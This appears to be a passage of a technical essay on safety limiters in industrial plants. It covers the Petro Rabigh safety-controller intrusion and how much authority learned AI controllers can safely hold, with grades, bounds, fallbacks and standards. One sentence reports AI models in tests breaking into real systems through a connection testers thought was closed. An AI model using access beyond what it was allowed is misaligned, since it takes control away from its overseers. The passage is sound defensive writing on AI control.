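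Each safety controller contained three processors that ran the same program and voted on the result. The security company FireEye found that the controllers shut down safely after a check detected a mismatch between the programs in redundant processors. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* (2017) quotes FireEye's assessment, made with moderate confidence, that the attackers stopped the plant by accident while developing a way to cause physical damage. A Schneider Electric director said that without the shutdown the malware could have stayed on the system for years.

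The mismatch between the processors protected the plant, but engineers shouldn't count on comparing processors as a defence against intruders. Manufacturers include these comparisons mainly to catch random hardware faults, which rarely affect all the processors in the same way. They can't detect a change that is identical in every processor.

The investigators found two failures of separation, the first in the networks. The refinery had a firewall between its business and operational networks, and the design appeared sound, but staff had configured it badly. The safety system was also connected to the operational network, contrary to recommended practice. In a single intrusion, the attackers gained access to both a workstation of the ordinary control system and the safety controllers.

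An alert from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) quotes American government analysts who note that a damaged safety system does not by itself upset a process that is working correctly. The main danger is a damaged safety system combined with malware that disturbs the process. This could be very harmful because no safety trip would stop the disturbance.

The other failure concerned a key switch on the front of each controller. When the switch was set to "run", the controller's program could not be changed. E&E News reports that the intruders could overwrite only the controllers that staff had left in "program". The operators' screens displayed alarms about this, but the operators dismissed them because plant procedures required them only to acknowledge such alarms once a day. Like the missing padlock at Buncefield, this simple protection depended on people returning the key to the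 right position.

### Is a networked limiter worth the risk?

A limiter on a network gives an intruder another target, and an intruder who controls it could prevent a necessary trip or cause a spurious one. Dragos considers an attack on a safety system more likely to cause a shutdown than physical damage, because damage would require detailed knowledge of the plant and usually the defeat of other layers of protection too. The shutdowns at Petro Rabigh still stopped production for 17 days.

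Removing the limiter would not help, since the intruders in that case had also reached the control system. Designers have to choose how much contact to allow between the limiter and everything else, and each restriction has a drawback.

| Measure | What it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only firewall | Commands and program changes from the plant network | Engineers must go to the safety workstation to make changes |
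| One-way link | All incoming traffic | Remote staff can receive data but can't adjust or reset anything |
| Fully separate network | Direct contact with the plant network | More wiring, and less use of the safety sensors' data in ordinary control |
| Physical key | Program changes while the key is in "run" | Someone must walk to the controller, and back again afterwards |
| Non-programmable backup | Any change made through software | One fixed limit, with its own maintenance and tests |

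A read-only firewall lets the control room display the limiter's readings but blocks attempts to change its program. Dragos points out that safety programs need changes much less often than ordinary control programs, so the extra trips to make changes on site should be rare. But the firewall is software, and a flaw or a wrong setting can let changes through. A data diode is a one-way link whose hardware can carry data only outwards. It can't protect against a laptop or memory stick that someone connects on the inside.

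The key is cheap but inconvenient to use. According to Darknet Diaries, a podcast about hacking, the walk from the control room to the controllers at Petro Rabigh takes ten minutes. An engineer working alone would have to walk out to turn the key, return to load the change, then go out and back again to restore the key. That is 40 minutes of walking for one change, which is a strong incentive to leave the key in "program". An alarm on the key's position helps only if someone has to act on it. A switch that returned to "run" by itself after an hour would not depend on anyone's memory, though it might interrupt a long job.

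The read-only firewall and the key both still let authorised people reprogram the computer, and an intruder may be able to imitate or deceive those people. A non-programmable backup removes that risk. At the tank, the float switch could cut the power to a second inlet valve at 9.885 m, whatever the networked limiter does. If both devices have the same setting, the backup doesn't reduce the tank's usable storage any further. But either device can cause a trip on its own (one-out-of-two voting), so spurious trips will be almost twice as frequent if both are equally prone to false alarms.

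A float switch can't adapt to a faster flow, which needs a lower setting, so somebody would have to move the switch before the flow changed. A programmable limiter with a flow meter could lower its setting automatically. It could also allow a higher level during a slow delivery, but an intruder could then raise the limit by falsifying the flow reading. The safest arrangement is to apply the asymmetric rule to the programmable limiter, so that it can only tighten the limit, and to set the float switch for the fastest flow the pipe can physically deliver.

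Some limits have no simple backup. No float or spring can measure how close a reactor's fuel is to being covered by a film of steam, and no single relay action is safe for an aircraft in every phase of flight. In these cases the limiter has to be a computer, and it stays independent only if it is isolated from the controller, designed differently and protected by restrictions on who can change it. For a tank or a pressure vessel, a device without software costs little compared with ten days of lost production, and the owner has to justify leaving it out.

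## What a learned controller may be allowed to change

A separate limiter prevents the example tank from overflowing whatever the controller does, provided the controller can't alter the limiter. This condition becomes more important with a learned controller, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by engineers. An engineer can read the tank's ordinary program to check that it shuts the valve at the target level, but can't check a trained neural network this way. The owner therefore has to decide what the network may change without knowing everything it might do.

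Koelemij (2026), in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, bases this decision on the software's authority (what it can change in the plant) instead of its capability (how well it predicts, reasons or optimises). A mediocre model that sets a reactor's temperature can overheat it directly, while a model that understands reactors very well but only writes reports can harm a reactor only by misleading people.

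Capable software may find authority that nobody meant to give it. In the incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, models broke into real systems through a connection that the testers thought was closed. Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, concludes that authority creates the risk and capability does not, but this is too simple for the most capable models. An owner should therefore count every password and network route within the software's reach.

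### Five grades of authority

The table sets out five grades for the tank, from the least authority to the most.

| Grade | Wrong or old data | Lost link | Compromised node | What still protects the tank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | Staff may postpone a needed repair | Advice stops | It can give false reassurance | Staff, ordinary controller, trip |
| Proposing set values | A person may approve a bad target | Proposals stop or arrive late | It can propose bad but plausible targets | Approval, bounds on the target, trip |
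| Setting values within fixed bounds | A bad target takes effect at once | The last target stays in force | It can choose the worst permitted target | Bounds, trip |
| Changing control logic | A faulty program goes into service | The faulty program keeps running | It can remove the bounds and the fallback | Trip |
| Changing trip settings | The trip acts too late | The wrong setting stays | It can disable the trip | A device without software, if there is one |

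Advice from maintenance software can weaken the protection even if no one touches the valve. The tank's trip develops 0.02 dangerous faults a year, and a yearly proof test keeps its average probability of failure at 0.01. If the owner follows the software's advice to test every two years instead, that probability doubles. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage or what they can see and hear.

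When software proposes set values, a person's approval is an independent check only if that person has information from another source. If the gauge sticks at 9.0 m, the software and the operator both work from 9.0 m. A proposal to fill for a fixed time can also go out of date before it is approved. Suppose the gauge correctly reads 9.0 m and the software proposes filling for another 12 minutes, which would bring the level to 9.72 m. If the operator approves this ten minutes later and the valve has been open all the while, the level will reach 10.32 m unless the trip stops it. A proposal to fill to 9.7 m avoids this problem.

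At the third grade, the learned controller might choose any target up to 9.7 m without approval. This bound protects against bad decisions, but not if the measurement is wrong. If the controller's gauge reads 0.8 m too low, a permitted target of 9.7 m corresponds to a true level of 10.5 m, and the separate float switch has to stop the flow. The bounds also have to match the assumptions behind the trip. If the controller may double the pipeline's flow, the level can rise 130 mm while the trip responds, so a trip that starts at a true level of 9.935 m can end at 10.065 m.

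Koelemij warns of small changes that look reasonable one at a time but together use up the plant's margin. One sign of this is that the trip has to act more often. In the earlier example, an ordinary controller would overfill the tank once in ten years without the trip, and the trip failed one time in a hundred, which gave one overflow in 1,000 years. With the same trip, a learned controller that tries out new ways of working might need it every month. If the trip has a hidden fault, it will then usually be needed before the yearly test reveals the fault, so nearly all of the 0.02 faults a year lead to an overflow, or about one overflow in 55 years.

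Unlike a change to a target, a change to control logic remains in effect after someone disconnects the learned software. A controller that keeps training while it runs belongs in this grade even if it only sets target levels, because the program that chooses those levels is changing. The owner needs an approved copy of the program stored where the learned software can't write to it, and a person who tests each new version before loading it.

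The last grade removes the protection that made the others tolerable. Koelemij would forbid AI and optimisation software to change trip settings, modify shutdown logic, suppress safety functions or bypass safeguards. The asymmetric rule described earlier allows one exception, letting software lower the tank's trip setting but never raise it. Something the software can't reach has to enforce that restriction, and at the tank it is the float switch fixed at 9.885 m.

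A learned controller's authority can also depend on conditions. Koelemij asks whether the data are fresh enough for the chosen action and whether the action suits the plant's current operating mode. The tank's owner might let the learned controller set targets only while the level reading is less than ten seconds old and agrees with the flow meter. If either condition fails, the local controller should return to a preset target, such as 9.0 m, because otherwise it would keep following the last target the learned controller set.

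### Learned controllers in service

Google's data centres moved from the second grade to the third. From 2016 a learned program recommended settings for the cooling equipment, and staff decided whether to use them. In August 2018 Google and DeepMind, an AI company also owned by Alphabet, announced that a newer version was applying the settings itself. Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud used readings from thousands of sensors to predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The software then chose the combination with the largest predicted saving among those that met its safety constraints.

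That choice went through several checks before it reached the equipment. The software discarded actions in which it had low confidence and checked the others against limits set by the operators. The control system at the data centre then checked the chosen action against its own limits. Staff could end AI control at any time, and the local system would then return to its ordinary rules. Google also confined the software to a narrower range than it might have used, which gave up some of the possible saving. Even so, the saving grew from about 12% to about 30% over nine months.

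The second check is stronger for a hard limit because it runs on the same side of the link as the equipment, so it still works if the cloud software fails or is taken over by an intruder. The confidence check can rightly only remove actions, but it may miss a stuck sensor whose reading looks normal. The tank's level rises 300 mm in one five-minute cycle, so a controller of this kind could choose target levels but could not replace the trip.

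In 2022 Google and DeepMind reported trials with Trane, a supplier of cooling equipment and controls, in other companies' buildings. Learned controllers saved about 9% of the energy at one site and 13% at the other.

Chemical plants are a harder test because a mistake can release flammable or toxic material. In January and February 2022, the Japanese company Yokogawa let a learned controller run part of a distillation column at a JSR chemical plant for 35 days. The controller used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trying actions and receiving a score for the results. It had to keep the liquid in the column at a suitable level and the product within specification while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional automatic control had not managed this, so operators had been adjusting the valves by hand. ENEOS Materials, which by then owned the plant, adopted the controller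 for regular use in 2023, and Yokogawa reported about 40% less steam use than under manual control.

In 2025, Yokogawa announced a larger application at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several learned controllers work together on the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. Yokogawa reported that this cut the use of steam and of the liquid that absorbs the gases by 10% to 15%, and electricity use by about 5%.

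These announcements report savings and periods of stable operation, but no trials with frozen sensors, falsified readings or a severed link. Google's design did include a fallback for such cases. Normal running is weak evidence about rare failures. If dangerous failures occur at random, 35 days without one shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 31 a year. The lowest dangerous failure rate that HSE lets a company claim for an ordinary control system is 10⁻⁵ an hour. Showing by operation alone that a controller does better than that, with the same confidence, would take about 34 years without a failure.

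Engineers can get an answer much sooner by deliberately causing faults on a simulator. They can freeze the tank's gauge at each level in turn, delay its readings, replay an old delivery or cut the link halfway through filling. The test passes if the level stays below 10.0 m every time, whatever the learned controller does. Engineers should also count how often the trip had to act, since a controller that relies on it in every test is not ready for more authority.

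### The guidance of December 2025

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, led by CISA and ASD's ACSC, published guidance on AI in operational technology. Their strictest statement is that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They explain that these models can produce plausible but false information, and that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own.

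The words "such as" leave the scope of the sentence unclear. Elsewhere the agencies describe small, pre-trained models that already run in some local controllers, and they list "maintaining a known safe state" as one of the tasks. They also expect that, as operators gain experience, software safety thresholds can shift from fixed values to the detection of unusual patterns. The agencies seem to reject language models for making safety decisions but leave some room for narrower learned software.

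For ordinary control, CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Where AI updates control logic, they recommend requiring a person to intervene at points triggered by a safety threshold, a different sensor or a change in the plant's state. Relying on a person suits decisions that can wait. Someone who needs ten minutes to respond can review the tank's target before a delivery, but can't replace the trip, because the level rises 0.6 m in that time.

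The agencies also ask for a fallback to conventional automation or manual operation, with thresholds for using it. The fallback needs its own source of information, because handing over when the tank's gauge has stuck doesn't help if the conventional controller uses the same gauge. To keep intruders from getting in through the AI, the agencies prefer that the plant send data out to it without giving it standing access to the plant. They suggest that contracts let the operator disable AI features, which may come built into new equipment. All of this guidance is voluntary.

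### The standards

Safety standards have been slow to cover learned software. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report numbered TR 5469, notes that mature functional safety standards don't deal with AI, and that some explicitly forbid it. The report covers three uses:

- AI inside a safety function, such as a trained model that decides when to shut the tank's valve.
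- Conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls, such as the float switch.
- AI as a tool for designing safety functions, such as a program that drafts the trip's logic.

The second use is the easiest to justify with existing methods, because the safety argument doesn't depend on what the AI does. Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a safety architecture, developed for Hitachi, that lets AI-based controllers work in industrial robots. The commercial reason for using such controllers is that most factory robots follow fixed programs and can't compensate for variations in material.

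ISO/IEC distinguish two situations for AI inside a safety function. Where scientists understand how the inputs determine the output, a model can be transparent and complete enough for engineers to show that it meets safety requirements. This is hard to show where no scientific model exists, which is often why people turned to machine learning. Training data may lack important cases. Further training on everyday data can make a model worse by steering it away from rare but real behaviour, and every update moves the software further from the version that engineers tested.

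A technical report informs readers but sets no requirements. The report's successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set some and covers the same three uses. It began as a single document, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*. On 6 May 2024 the committee replaced that project with two, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* for requirements and *Part 2* for guidance. *Part 3*, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

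Engineers are to use Part 1 of the new specification together with the functional safety standards that already apply, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN. The main existing standard, IEC 61508, is also changing, and The 61508 Association expects a third edition in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*. An owner who installs a learned controller before then has to build much of the safety case from general principles.

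### Learned software inside the protection

Koelemij argues that protection should stay entirely outside the AI. Process safety assumes that operators, sensors, software and controllers will all be wrong at some point. An attacker can also lead a learned controller into unsafe decisions while it appears to work normally. Protection must therefore not depend on the controller being trustworthy. Koelemij also wants it to be deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same action, and validated independently by people.

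The first part of this argument is sound, but it doesn't rule out all learned software. A second learned program with its own sensors and no connection to the controller would also be separate, and a trained network with fixed weights can be deterministic. The case against using learned software as a trip therefore depends on whether anyone can validate it by showing how often it will miss a real hazard.

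For a simple pass-or-fail test, the method used earlier for reactor calculations gives the number of trials. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses no more than a given share of hazards, it has to catch every one of these:

| Largest share missed | Independent hazards it must catch | Matches the upper end of |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | SIL 1 |
| 1% | 299 | SIL 2 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | SIL 3 |

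Twenty-nine realistic overfill tests are feasible, and 2,995 may be feasible on a simulator. But the tests have to represent the hazards that will occur, and a simulator contains only those its designers thought of. Retraining the detector also restarts the count. A float switch needs far fewer tests because engineers know how it works and which parts can fail.

The argument for learned detection is that it could catch hazards that no fixed trip is set to catch. A trip compares one or a few quantities with set values, so it can miss equipment that is failing while every reading is still within its normal range. For example, a pump may draw slightly more current, vibrate slightly more and deliver slightly less than it did last month. ISO/IEC consider the main reason to use AI in safety functions to be its potential to provide new ways of reducing risk.

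Detecting a dangerous pattern doesn't always require learning. At Buncefield, an ordinary comparison of level and flow would have exposed the stuck gauge. At Three Mile Island, engineers could have written a rule to flag falling pressure combined with a rising water level. If people can describe a dangerous pattern, conventional logic can check for it and is easier to test. Learned detection adds most where nobody can write the rule. For example, a driverless car has to recognise a pedestrian in a camera image, which no simple sensor like a float switch can do. Koelemij writes about high-hazard process plants, where simple physical measurements are usually available.

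How much authority a detector can have often depends on its false alarms. Suppose the tank has one dangerous event in ten years that its trip can't detect, and a learned detector would catch 80% of such events. The detector checks the tank once a minute and raises a false alarm in one check out of 100,000. A year has 525,600 minutes, so it raises about 5.3 false alarms a year. It catches 0.08 real events a year, which makes about 66 false alarms for each real event caught. CISA and ASD's ACSC ask owners to compare false alarms with the frequency of real events.

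With these figures, the detector should not shut the valve by itself. It could put the tank into the "hold" stage described earlier, so that someone checks the level. If better training reduced false alarms to one in ten million checks, there would be one about every 19 years, and letting the detector shut the valve would cause very little disruption.

A design for the tank can satisfy both positions if the float switch keeps its fixed setting and direct wiring, and the learned detector can cause extra trips but can't prevent or delay any. If the detector misses a hazard, the tank is then no worse protected than before. This arrangement depends on the extra trips leading to a safe state, which is doubtful for a generator on a strained grid, and on staff not relaxing the float switch's proof tests because they trust the detector. A detector that relies on the controller's telemetry also offers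 little protection against someone who has falsified that telemetry.

### Adoption and fallback

In *Load-Bearing*, published by the Carnegie Endowment on 3 December, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems they still struggle with. They expect AI to gradually displace human workers, leaving fewer chances for people to step in or reverse a decision. They want remedies now because later changes may be too expensive. After the Blue Cut fire, one manufacturer could not easily correct many of the solar inverters it had already installed, which supports their concern about later changes.

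Lee (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, arguing that monitoring lags behind the spread of AI in industrial systems. Lee runs Dragos, which sells such monitoring, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The published results from Google and Yokogawa are consistent with his concern, but they cover only a few sites. They report the benefits of learned control in detail and include much less evidence about how it behaves when it loses reliable information.

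Pendleton and colleagues also point out that AI helps to manage electricity, water and communications, while its data centres depend on all three. A grid operator whose learned controller runs in a distant data centre could lose it in the blackout it is supposed to help repair. Both the staff and the equipment that restart the grid therefore have to be able to work without it. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skill to run a plant by hand.

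Practice can preserve that skill and also tests the fallback. The tank's owner could turn off the learned controller for one eight-hour shift a month and let the ordinary controller and the operators handle the deliveries. That is 96 hours a year, so the owner would lose about 1% of what the learned controller saves.
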